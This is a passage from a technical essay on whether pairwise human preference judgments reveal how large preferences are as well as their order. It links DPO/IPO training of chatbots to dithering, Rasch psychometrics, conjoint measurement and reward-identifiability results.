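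According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, ordinary RLHF is less affected because its reward model underfits the data. Regularisation keeps the rewards finite, so the penalty for moving away from the starting model still works. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although an engineer can still stop training early. If their explanation is right, ordinary RLHF works partly because its reward model fits the data less closely than the formula would allow. The finite reward gaps used to train the chatbot depend on the engineer's settings as well as on the raters.

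The researchers tested DPO on a toy problem with three possible responses. They supplied one comparison of each pair, with no contradictions, and trained for 18,000 steps. DPO put almost all the probability on the winner at every penalty strength they tried. They also found that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins towards zero, and argue that this second effect is more common in real data. When there are many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses appear only once and lose. The chatbot then learns from one person's opinion never to give them.

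The researchers left tests on language models for future work, but later writers accept their diagnosis. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the infinite gap as DPO's degenerate solution, and says that in practice the model memorises the training data. Zhao shows that each DPO update shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens. This slows the gap's growth without stopping it, so the damage to a chatbot depends on how long its developers train it.

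*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that $\beta$, the coefficient in DPO's formula, is the strength of the penalty divided by the scale of the raters' noise. Engineers usually set the noise scale to 1. If the raters are much less noisy than that, $\beta$ should be larger, and near-unanimous answers would then imply only modest gaps.

### A finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. They show that, when the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximise the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 99 to 99.9 percent increases them as much as raising it from 50 to 91 percent, so a lot of the training goes into comparisons that are already nearly certain. IPO instead maximises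 the win rate itself, which can't exceed 100 percent.

In practice, IPO adjusts the language model to minimise this quantity, averaged over the comparisons:

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the rater picked, $y_l$ is the one she rejected, and $h$ measures how far training has shifted the log-odds in favor of $y_w$. DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, but IPO's squared error grows again once $h$ passes $1/(2\beta)$. If a chatbot starts out equally likely to give two responses and every rater prefers the first, IPO raises the first response's probability to 62 percent with $\beta$ at 1 and to 99 percent with $\beta$ at 0.1. DPO's optimum is 100 percent in both cases.

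IPO still uses disagreement when a pair has several raters. Each vote for A pulls the shift towards $1/(2\beta)$, and each vote for B pulls it towards $-1/(2\beta)$. The squared error is smallest at the average, which is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$ if a share $p$ of the raters picked A. The shift is $0.47/\beta$ for the medical answers that raters split 97 to 3, and $0.1/\beta$ for the poems that they split 60 to 40. The medical shift is about five times the shift for the poems, compared with almost nine times under Bradley-Terry.

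IPO keeps the gap from growing without limit by letting the engineer choose a finite target, but it doesn't measure preference strength when all raters agree. Every unanimous pair gets the same target, whether the losing response gave a fatal drug dose or misplaced a comma.

IPO has another weakness. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that it controls only the ratio between two responses' probabilities and doesn't keep each probability near its starting value. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in their appendix, in which a chatbot has three possible responses and raters compare only two of them. Any probability for the third is then equally good under IPO, provided the first two keep the right ratio. They prove that IPO has a unique solution only if the comparisons cover every response the starting model might give.

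### Adding noise on purpose

Signal engineers sometimes face the same problem with sensors, and they solve it by adding noise. Suppose a sensor shows only whether a voltage is above or below zero. If the voltage is 3, the sensor reads "above" every time, as it would for a voltage of 0.1 or 300. If an engineer adds a random voltage before each reading, with every value from −10 to 10 equally likely, the sensor reads "above" whenever the random voltage is greater than −3. This happens 65 percent of the time, and the sensor reads "below" the other 35 percent. The difference between these proportions is 0.3, and multiplying it by 10 gives the original voltage of 3.

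This technique is called dithering. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization*, state the general rule. If the unknown number is $x$ and the added noise ranges evenly from $-\gamma$ to $\gamma$, then:

$$P(\text{above}) - P(\text{below}) = \frac{\gamma + x}{2\gamma} - \frac{\gamma - x}{2\gamma} = \frac{x}{\gamma}$$

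The rule fails when $x$ lies outside the range of the noise. Voltages of 12 and 1,000 both read "above" every time, even with the noise. But a range wider than necessary increases the error. With 1,000 readings, the typical error in measuring the 3 volts is about 0.3 if the noise reaches 10 volts, and about 3 if it reaches 100.

*1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to whole tables of preferences. The task is to fill in a table of how much each person likes each film, using only thumbs up or thumbs down. In the simplest case, each entry is a number for the person multiplied by a number for the film. Without noise, the sizes of the entries cannot be recovered even if everyone rates every film, because replacing all the numbers with others of the same sign leaves every rating unchanged. If random noise sometimes flips the weaker opinions, the sizes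 can be recovered, provided they stay within a known limit.

The researchers simulated tables with 500 rows and 500 columns and observed 15 percent of the entries, each only as a plus or minus sign. Their estimates were poor with very little added noise, better with a moderate amount, and poor again with a lot. They also proved that when the noise is about as large as the numbers, recording only the sign loses almost nothing compared with recording the full noisy number.

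They then tested their method on 100,000 real film ratings between 1 and 5. They reduced 95,000 of these to "above average" or "below average", and the method correctly predicted the side of the average for 73 percent of the rest. A standard method that used the full scores was right for 60 percent. This doesn't mean that discarding information helps, because the test only measured predictions about the side of the average. The researchers also suspect that the standard method did worse because it treated a 5 as exactly 5, when some viewers would have gone higher.

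Raters' inconsistency can serve the same purpose as the noise an engineer adds in dithering. One important difference is that nobody knows the scale of the raters' noise in advance. The engineer knows how much noise she added, so she can estimate the signal in volts. If she believed the noise reached 10 volts when it really reached 20, she would estimate 1.5 volts instead of 3.

For the noise to show how far apart two answers are, it must also enter before the rater decides. *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) treats errors in the quantity being measured separately from errors that flip the recorded answer afterwards. A rater who wavers between two answers makes the first kind of error, and she wavers more when the answers are close. A rater who always knows which answer is better, but clicks at random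 one time in ten, makes the second kind. She picks the better answer 95 percent of the time, whether it is slightly or vastly better. Her errors make the Bradley-Terry estimate finite, at 2.9, but that number depends only on how often she clicks at random.

Baraniuk and colleagues vary the threshold without noise, shifting it by known amounts that they choose based on earlier readings. For a voltage between −10 and 10, an engineer can ask whether it is above 0, then above 5, then above 2.5, and so on. Ten perfectly consistent answers locate it to within 0.02 volts. To do the same with raters, she would need to make one response better or worse by a known amount. The theorems on what noiseless comparisons reveal about a reward address when questions can provide such a known difference.

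## Does psychological measurement depend on error?

A school test produces much the same kind of data as a chatbot rater. Each pupil passes or fails each question, and psychologists use the results to try to work out how far apart the pupils are in ability. The usual methods rely on pupils' inconsistency, such as failing an easy question but passing a hard one. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether distances measured this way are real.

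### Guttman scales and the Rasch model

In 1944 the sociologist Louis Guttman described a set of questions that would rank people perfectly. On a Guttman scale, anyone who passes a hard question also passes every easier one. A score of 2 therefore shows that the person passed the two easiest questions.

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a less strict model in 1960. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of passing a question equal the person's ability $\theta$ minus the question's difficulty $\delta$:

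$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a person and a question in place of the two competitors. The table shows three people and three questions, with each person's ability and each question's difficulty in brackets. Each cell gives the result on a Guttman scale, then the chance of passing under the Rasch model.

| Person | Addition (−2) | Long division (0) | Algebra (2) |
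|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (4) | pass, 99.8% | pass, 98% | pass, 88% |
| Ben (1) | pass, 95% | pass, 73% | fail, 27% |
| Cara (−1) | pass, 73% | fail, 27% | fail, 5% |

The passes and fails would be the same if Ann's ability were 400, so they show only the order. The percentages also show distances. On every question, Ben's odds of passing are 7.4 times Cara's, which corresponds to a gap of 2 in ability. Ann's odds are 20 times Ben's, which corresponds to a gap of 3.

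People normally answer each question once, so nobody sees these percentages directly. But suppose a psychologist looks at everyone who passed exactly one of two questions with difficulties $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. The chance that such a person passed the first is:

$$\frac{e^{\theta - \delta_1}}{e^{\theta - \delta_1} + e^{\theta - \delta_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\delta_2 - \delta_1)}}$$

Ability cancels out when we compare long division and algebra using only people who passed exactly one of them. Of these people, 88 percent should have passed long division. The other 12 percent, who passed only algebra, let us estimate how much harder algebra is. On a Guttman scale, nobody passes only the harder item, so the data are completely separated and the estimated gap in difficulty is infinite.

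### The Rasch paradox

The psychologist Joel Michell finds this dependence on mistakes suspicious. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he imagines that psychologists could eliminate every source of error in a test, such as distraction or lucky guesses. Cutting the noise in the table to a tenth brings every chance of passing to within 0.005 percentage points of 0 or 100, so the answers almost always form a Guttman scale. The Rasch paradox is that a psychologist with these much better observations can only rank Ann, Ben and Cara, while with the noisier data she could also estimate that Ann's lead over Ben was one and a half times Ben's lead over Cara.

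Michell compares the psychologist to an astronomer who thinks she sees planets around a star through a haze. If the haze cleared and the planets vanished, she would conclude that the haze had produced them. He thinks psychologists should likewise want independent evidence for distances that would vanish if the error did.

In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) argues that psychologists get "what they want most (measures) from what they know least", which is the shape of random error. Suppose a person passes a question when her ability plus a random error is at least as great as the question's difficulty. Without the error, a pass shows only that her ability is at least equal to the difficulty. Any information about how far her ability is from the difficulty comes from the assumed shape of the error, which nobody has observed.

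The comparison with the haze proves less than it seems to. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they are taller than 150, 170 and 190 centimetres. Accurate answers form a perfect Guttman scale, but that doesn't make height merely ordinal. If the researcher lost her record of the three heights, people's mistakes near each one could help her work out how far apart they were. More accurate answers would remove that evidence without changing anyone's height.

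Michell's point about the shape of the error is harder to answer. The engineer in the dithering example knows what noise she added and that voltage is a quantity. A psychologist measuring mathematical ability has to assume that the error has a particular shape and that the ability is a quantity.

### Replies to Michell

In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) defend the assumption as an ordinary scientific hypothesis. Few if any psychological tests form perfect Guttman scales, so a realistic model has to allow for mistakes. In their view, ability exists independently of the test, and the Rasch model is a hypothesis about how ability produces people's answers. Psychologists regularly check such models against data and reject many of them.

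They concede that these checks cannot test the assumption that ability is a quantity on its own. The model may instead fit badly because the questions depend on two abilities or because the curve has the wrong shape. But they point out that no science tests its hypotheses in isolation. They also agree with Michell's criticism of the common practice of adding up people's answers and calling the total a measurement without further justification.

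Michell accepts that every test needs background assumptions, but he denies that psychologists are seriously testing the assumption that the attributes they measure are quantitative. None of the six textbooks he checked considered that a model might fit badly because the attribute isn't quantitative. Test designers also drop the questions that fit worst, which makes the remaining ones more likely to fit. These are good reasons to distrust a successful fit, though they don't show that the assumption is false. Michell says he would drop the charge of bad science against anyone who openly treated the assumption as provisional.

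Klaas Sijtsma argued in 2012 that the paradox doesn't exist, and Stephen Humphry replied in 2013 that it can occur if the measurement procedure is precise enough. Sijtsma and Emons (2013), in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, answered that the debate confuses formal models, ideas about how people respond to questions, and the data people produce. A mathematician can reduce the noise in a formula without limit, but that doesn't show whether real people could ever answer with so little noise. If they did, a psychologist would need a different model for their answers, but the Rasch model could still be right for people who make mistakes.

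This removes the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about the shape of the error. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, still considers the paradox genuine. According to the textbook chapter *Measurement Theory*, Sijtsma thought that Michell's standards would halt psychological research, but he also criticised the view of Michell's opponents that statistical models had already made psychological measurement possible.

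### What a good fit shows

Many psychologists say a test that fits the Rasch model measures ability on an interval scale, on which equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in ability. One way to check this is to see which changes to the numbers preserve the fit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted chances the same, because the formula uses only the differences between abilities and difficulties. Doubling them all changes the predicted chances, so the unit seems to be fixed.

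But a psychologist can also replace every ability and difficulty with its exponential and compare ratios, as Baccelli and Mongin did with utilities. On that scale, doubling every number leaves the fit unchanged, but adding 10 to every number spoils it. More generally, she can stretch some parts of the ability scale and squeeze others, provided she keeps the order and redraws the curves to match. Everyone keeps the same chance of passing each question, so the model fits exactly as well as before. Ann's lead over Ben is one and a half times Ben's lead over Cara on the original scale, but 22 times as large on the exponential scale.

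A defender of the Rasch model can reply that its usual scale is the simplest, because it turns the log-odds into a difference. Simplicity is a reason to use the scale, but it isn't evidence that ability comes in those units. The argument also applies to noisy answers, so it doesn't depend on what would happen if error disappeared.

A simulation in *Measurement and Mind* (2024) gives another reason not to rely on a good fit. It generated perfect Guttman answers from 1,000 imaginary people to ten questions, then mixed in random answers in steps of 5 percent, with 100 datasets at each step. A standard statistical test rejected the Rasch model when up to about 35 percent of the answers were random, but detected no misfit from about 65 percent. People's answers became less consistent across the ten questions as the share of random answers rose, so the data that fitted the model best provided the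 least information about anyone's ability.

This is partly because pure coin tosses follow the Rasch model, with every ability equal to every difficulty. The datasets with about 65 percent random answers are more informative. If the random answers are coin tosses, people pass 67.5 percent of the questions within their ability and 32.5 percent of those beyond it, no matter how far above or below their ability the questions are. The Rasch model assumes that the pass rate rises smoothly instead of jumping, and the test failed to detect the difference.

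The researchers conclude that a good fit doesn't show whether a psychological attribute has sizes or only an order. The simulation supports this, but it doesn't show that abilities lack sizes. The researchers gave the simulated people abilities that had sizes, drawn from a normal distribution, and lost the sizes only when they turned those abilities into passes and fails.

### The attenuation paradox

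Psychologists found a related problem long before the dispute over the Rasch model. They call a test reliable if people would get about the same scores on an equivalent test. In 1945 Harold Gulliksen noticed that, past a certain point, making a test more reliable makes its scores less closely related to people's true ability, when they should become more closely related. Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954.

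In *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, Engelhard (1993) recounts an explanation by the psychologist Ledyard Tucker. If every question on a ten-question test is equally hard and perfectly reliable, the only possible scores are 0 and 10, because anyone who passes one question passes them all. Suppose the questions have difficulty 0 and two people have abilities of 0.5 and 2. Without error, both score 10. With the noise of the Rasch model, they would average 6.2 and 8.8, and a psychologist could start to tell them apart.

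Tucker (1946), in *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items*, calculated how consistent a test's questions should be. For a test of 100 equally hard questions, scores track ability most closely when the correlation between any two questions is below 0.3. Tucker was amazed by how low the best reliabilities were. He still advised test designers that it was safer to make reliability too high than too low, as Engelhard reports in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*.

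Linacre (1996), in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, simulated 1,000 groups of 114 people taking tests of 40 questions, whose difficulties spanned 2 units on the Rasch scale. Some groups varied much more in ability than others. The more varied the group, the more reliable its scores were. But once the standard deviation of ability passed 2 units, the correlation between scores and ability began to fall, because the test compressed a wide range of abilities into a narrow range of scores. When the scores were converted into Rasch estimates, the correlation didn't begin to fall until the standard deviation reached 3 units.

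The paradox may be rare in practice. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, found that it occurs over a smaller range when the analyst allows for a curved relationship between scores and ability. He thought that people greatly exaggerated how often it affects real tests. He also argued that one overall figure for a test doesn't show how well the test separates people at a particular level of ability. The same question can be nearly useless for telling apart two very able people but informative for two average ones. Similarly, the same amount of noise suits some pairs of chatbot answers and not others.

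Test designers can also avoid the problem without adding error, by varying the difficulty of the questions. Ten error-free questions of different difficulty sort people into as many as eleven groups, whereas ten equally hard ones sort them into two. Similarly, ten perfectly consistent raters who all approve answers above the same standard are no more informative than one. But varying the difficulty only makes the ordering finer. To measure the distances between groups, a psychologist must also know how much the questions differ in difficulty.

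### Sizes from error-free choices

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that perfectly consistent orderings can sometimes reveal sizes. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, applies when two factors contribute separately to an outcome and their contributions add together.

Suppose a woman is comparing job offers that differ only in salary and weeks of holiday, and she never contradicts herself. She considers 40,000 dollars with six weeks exactly as good as 50,000 dollars with four. She also considers 50,000 dollars with six weeks exactly as good as 65,000 dollars with four. If $u$ is the value of a salary in thousands of dollars and $v$ is the value of a number of weeks, then:

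$$u(50) - u(40) = v(6) - v(4) = u(65) - u(50)$$

Both raises are worth the same two weeks of holiday to her, so 50,000 dollars is halfway in value between 40,000 and 65,000. She has revealed the relative sizes of two differences without giving any inconsistent answers. By finding more such matches, an experimenter can build a scale of salaries equally spaced in value.

The experimenter can also check whether the values really add up. Suppose the woman prefers 65,000 dollars with six weeks to 50,000 dollars with eight. Together with her first match, this gives:

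$$u(50) + v(4) = u(40) + v(6)$$

$$u(65) + v(6) > u(50) + v(8)$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling $u(50)$ and $v(6)$ leaves $u(65) + v(4) > u(40) + v(8)$. She must therefore prefer 65,000 dollars with four weeks to 40,000 dollars with eight. This rule is called double cancellation, and there are longer rules of the same kind. Her choices might break the rule if, for example, extra holiday were worth more to her when she could afford to travel. Adding a value for salary to a separate value for holiday could not then explain all her choices.

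Error-free test answers don't allow this, even though they also depend on two factors, ability and difficulty. If Ben passes a question on long division, his ability is at least equal to its difficulty, but we can't tell whether he passed by a wider margin than Ann did on algebra. The woman can compare any two combinations of salary and holiday directly, but a psychologist can order combinations of person and question only by their chances of passing, and without error every chance is 0 or 100 percent.

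When there is error, the Rasch model predicts that these chances obey the cancellation rules. If the abler person faces the easier question, order alone determines who has the better chance, so Michell wants psychologists to test the prediction with comparisons in which the abler person faces the harder question. He considers even these tests second best, because their evidence about sizes still comes from error. He would be more convinced if a theory of how people solve the questions predicted the results in advance.

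Some of his opponents now partly agree with him. Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008), in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*, concede that a good fit to the Rasch model doesn't automatically amount to conjoint measurement, although they think it could in principle. Borsboom and Mellenbergh accept the cancellation rules as a useful check, but not as a requirement for measurement. For example, one question might be easier than another for most students but harder for the cleverest, because it misleads them into looking for a complicated answer. The chances of answering correctly could then break the rules even if ability had definite sizes.

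There is little evidence from real tests so far. *Measurement and Mind* describes a 2011 study by Andrew Kyngdon in which reading data fitted the Rasch model but satisfied the cancellation rules only under specific conditions. Graves (*In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, 2003) argues that exact rules will always fail if the dataset is large enough, because no real answer depends on only one ability. He suggests tolerating small deviations from the rules, as engineers do when they use Newtonian mechanics to build bridges. That seems reasonable, provided psychologists decide before looking at the data how large a deviation to tolerate.

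Conjoint measurement can therefore provide sizes without relying on noise, but it has other requirements. The experimenter must be able to vary the two factors separately and find close matches between many combinations. The experimenter must also choose to add the values, since multiplying their exponentials would explain the same choices equally well. The resulting unit doesn't depend on error. The woman's salary scale uses two weeks of holiday as its unit, so it would stay the same if she became more careless, as long as her underlying preferences didn't change. Comparing her scale with someone else's would still require assuming that both people value those two weeks equally.

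## Can a reward be learned from perfectly consistent judges?

The woman comparing job offers revealed the relative sizes of her preferences without contradicting herself. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a more general version of her case, asking which kinds of human judgment are enough to determine a reward and which leave it undetermined no matter how many judgments an engineer collects.

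Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, sort possible rewards into groups for each kind of data. Two rewards belong to the same group if they would produce exactly the same data, so even unlimited data could not distinguish them. A kind of data is more informative when its groups are smaller. For example, error-free comparisons of three answers put rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in the same group as rewards of 1, 2 and 100.

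The researchers also call two rewards equivalent for a purpose if they lead to the same result when used for it. Data are good enough for that purpose if any rewards that can't be told apart using the data are equivalent for it. For example, an engineer who only wants to find the best course of action doesn't need to know the unit of the reward, because doubling every reward leaves the best course unchanged.

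### Noisy and error-free comparisons

The theorems concern an agent, such as a robot, that earns a reward at each step. A judge compares sequences of steps. The value of a sequence is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. If the discount factor is 0.9, two consecutive rewards of 1 are worth 1.9 in total.

Suppose the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known noise scale $s$. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons then reveal the reward of every step that the robot could possibly take. To find the reward $R$ of one step, they have the judge choose between that step and an empty sequence, which is worth nothing. If she picks the step with probability $p$, then:

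$$R = s \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $s$ at 1, a step that the judge picks 88 percent of the time has a reward of 2. The empty sequence also provides a zero point, which comparisons of chatbot answers lack. If she can compare only complete runs from the robot's starting point, her choices still show how much better one run is than another, but not how the reward is divided among the steps.

Now suppose the judge always picks the sequence with the higher value. Her answers reveal less, and how much less depends on the robot's environment. At best, they determine the rewards except for their unit. At worst, they show only the order of the rewards and which ones are above or below zero, so rewards with different relative sizes could produce the same answers.

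The best case can arise when the robot repeatedly chooses between a small reward and a large one. Because the rewards add up in a known way, the small reward can serve as a unit for measuring the large one. If the judge is indifferent between one large reward and two small ones in a row, the large reward must be 1.9 times the small one. If she instead prefers one large reward to two small ones, but three small ones to one large one, the large reward is between 1.9 and 2.71 times the small one. Comparisons of longer sequences narrow the range.

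Skalse and colleagues illustrate the worst case with an environment that has only one nonzero reward, where stretching the rewards is no different from changing their unit. The problem is clearer with a robot that takes one rewarded step and then stops. The judge never sees two rewards added together, so rewards of 1 and 2 produce the same judgments as rewards of 1 and 100. The same is true for a rater who compares single chatbot answers without error.

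The noisy judge's choice rates also reveal everything that the error-free judge's choices would, because she picks the better sequence more than half the time. But Skalse and colleagues caution that she must compare each pair many times, because the sizes come from exact choice rates. They add that her noise must have the assumed form, since many other kinds of noise, such as occasional random clicks, don't reveal sizes. Chatbot training data usually lack these repeated comparisons, and engineers generally assume that the noise has the required form.

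### Learning from biased people

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked whether an irrational person might reveal more about her goals than a rational one. They simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check an estimate against it.

Their first experiment used 20 small artificial worlds, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible rewards. A simulated person knew the true reward and acted on it. An observer who knew how the simulated person made decisions watched up to 30 of her steps, then assigned a probability to each possible reward. The researchers measured the observer's log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true reward. An observer who considered all 64 rewards equally likely would score about 4.2, and one who was certain of the right answer would score 0.

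One simulated person was fully rational. The others each had one of eight biases, at various strengths. Some chose partly at random, following the Bradley-Terry formula. Others planned only a few steps ahead, expected too much good luck, or misjudged their control over chance events. Given enough steps, the observer could infer the reward better from a biased person than from the rational one, for at least one strength of seven of the eight biases. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses, which the researchers modelled on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

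Chan and colleagues also prove that noise can help, using the example of a person choosing between two actions. The first action earns a whole number of points and the second earns none. A rational person always takes the first, whether it earns 1 point or 1,000, so an observer can't learn the amount from her choices. A person with a noise scale of 1 takes the first action more often the more it earns, so her choice rate identifies the amount. But the proof assumes that the observer knows the exact rate, which could take an enormous number of choices to measure. For example, this person takes the second action about 1.2 times in 10,000 choices when the first earns 9 points, and about 0.5 times when it earns 10.

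Most of the biases don't involve inconsistency, however. Someone who always plans exactly five steps ahead can be perfectly consistent and still reveal more about her rewards than a rational person would. In another experiment, people crossed a grid of ice towards two rewards, one of them beyond a hole. In one example, the rational person always went around the hole to the larger reward, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or nothing. The short-sighted person went to the smaller reward only when it was worth 1, so her choice revealed its value.

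The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and the observer's log loss was 1.38, about the same as for a blind guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to them, and otherwise merged normally. Because their behaviour changed with the reward, the observer learned more, and its log loss was 0.69. A bias that a person applies with perfect consistency can produce such changes, as random errors can.

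All this depends on the observer knowing the bias. When the observer assumed that a biased person was rational apart from Bradley-Terry noise, the estimates were sometimes worse than if the observer had ignored her behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer who assumes only noise will conclude that the two rewards are worth about the same. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to avoid the worst errors.

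RLHF relies on a similar assumption about noise. The danger may differ, because a rater who compares two finished answers doesn't have to plan a route. But she may have other biases, such as a liking for long answers, and a reward model trained on the assumption that her errors are random will learn the bias as part of the reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate. They derive conditions for how far people's behaviour can depart from several standard models before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. Learning the bias from the same behaviour as the reward does not easily solve this problem. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an algorithm which looks for the simplest joint explanation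 may fail to separate the bias from the reward.

### Choices between gambles

Judges who make no errors can still reveal how much better one outcome is than another if they choose between uncertain outcomes. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1, a safe one 0 and a disaster $-c$. The order of the three is the same for every positive $c$, so ranking them does not reveal its value. But a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the good outcome and a 10 percent chance of the disaster is worth $0.9 - 0.1c$ on average, which is better than the safe outcome only if $c$ is below 9. A judge's choice between the gamble and the safe outcome therefore reveals whether her $c$ is below or above 9.

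An experimenter can find $c$ by changing the odds. If the judge is indifferent when the chance of the good outcome is $p$, the gamble must be worth zero to her:

$$p - (1-p)c = 0, \qquad c = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The experimenter can start with even odds and halve the remaining range of $p$ after each answer. Ten perfectly consistent answers locate $p$ to within 0.001. If $p$ is about 0.9, this locates $c$ to within about 0.1. The known odds serve the same purpose as the known thresholds that located a voltage without noise.

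Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for lotteries, which are gambles over complete runs of a robot. If a judge consistently prefers the lottery with the higher average value, her ranking of all possible lotteries determines the value of every run, up to the choice of zero point and unit. The proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem. As with noisy comparisons of complete runs, the ranking doesn't show how the reward is divided among the steps, but that division doesn't affect which lottery is best.

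Judges can reveal sizes in this way without answering questions about artificial gambles. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied what an observer can learn from ordinary decisions under uncertainty. In one of their examples, an official must decide whether to quarantine travellers during an outbreak. Her decision about a traveller who has symptoms but no test result shows how she weighs public health against freedom of movement, while releasing a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test doesn't, because any official would do that.

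Suppose quarantining a healthy traveller costs $k$ and releasing an infected one costs $1-k$. If the chance of infection is $q$, quarantine costs $k(1-q)$ on average and release costs $(1-k)q$. Quarantine is the better choice when:

$$(1-k)q \geq k(1-q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad q \geq k$$

The official should therefore quarantine everyone whose chance of infection is at least $k$. If she switches from release to quarantine at 20 percent, she treats a missed infection as four times as bad as a needless quarantine.

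Laidlaw and Russell calculate how many decisions an observer needs to see to find the switching point. If the travellers' chances of infection are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, about 74 decisions are enough to find it to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. If every traveller is certainly infected or certainly healthy, the observer can't find it from any number of decisions. Under further conditions, they show that an observer can also learn how people weigh the two kinds of mistake when those people ignore some of the evidence, such as an emergency doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate.

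The official never has to contradict herself, because the uncertainty is about the travellers' health. Her switching point doesn't depend on a noise scale. If another official switches at 40 percent, an observer can conclude that he gives missed infections less weight relative to needless quarantines, without worrying that he may simply be less careful.

But this conclusion assumes that both officials judge the chances of infection correctly and try to minimise the average cost. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that real people may not decide this way. Suppose a judge treats a 10 percent chance of disaster as if it were 20 percent. She will refuse the 90/10 gamble whenever her $c$ is above 4, but an experimenter who assumes she judges the chance correctly will conclude that her $c$ is above 9. Ordinary chatbot comparisons contain no gambles, so they avoid this problem but also don't provide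 this evidence about sizes.

### When is order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a system that generates several answers and returns the best one only needs to know how those answers rank. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model is always optimal for this purpose if it ranks every pair correctly.

Training a chatbot with RLHF is different. At its ideal end point, the odds between two responses depend on the gap between their rewards and on the penalty strength $\beta$:

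$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose a chatbot answers a question safely 99 percent of the time and disastrously 1 percent of the time. The safe answer is worth 0, the disastrous one $-c$, and $\beta$ is 1. If $c$ is 1, training reduces the rate of disasters to about 1 in 270. If $c$ is 9, the rate falls to about 1 in 800,000. Error-free comparisons would be the same in both cases, and training on them with DPO would drive the disaster rate towards zero.

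An engineer can still run RLHF on order alone by converting it into numbers. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each reward with the chance that the response beats a random response from the starting model, counting ties as half a win. Training on this score maximises the trained model's win rate against the starting model, minus the usual penalty. IPO has the same goal. In the example, the safe answer scores 0.505 and the disastrous one 0.005. The gap is 0.5 whether $c$ is 1 or 9, so training makes the disaster equally rare in both cases.

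Balashankar and colleagues found that this method matched or beat leading alternatives on win rates for helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation. These results show that order alone can be enough to produce answers that usually win. But a win rate counts narrow and wide wins equally, so it can't show whether the chatbot has become better at avoiding the worst mistakes.

Engineers sometimes also change the sizes of reward differences deliberately. Bradley-Terry rewards count improvements of the same size equally, even when the answer is already good. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) treats this as a flaw and instead uses the logarithm of the probability that a response beats a chosen reference answer. Raising a response from 3 points below the reference to level with it then counts as an improvement of 2.4, while raising it from 3 points above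 to 6 points above counts as only 0.05. The ranking of responses stays the same, but training puts more weight on fixing poor answers. The engineer has to decide whether that is desirable, because the raters' choices don't settle it.

The size of the gaps between rewards also affects how quickly a chatbot learns. If the answers it writes during training get nearly equal rewards, each adjustment is tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly.

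The researchers tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model in place of true human preferences. They compressed its rewards into a narrower range without changing their order, then compared them with rewards from five models they had trained. Those five ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the language model's own answer pairs correctly, but separated the answers more widely. The language model improved significantly more slowly with the compressed rewards, which kept the perfect ranking, than with the less accurate models. All the rewards had been put on a common scale, so a difference in units doesn't explain the result. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because a chatbot can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

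### What normalising rewards removes

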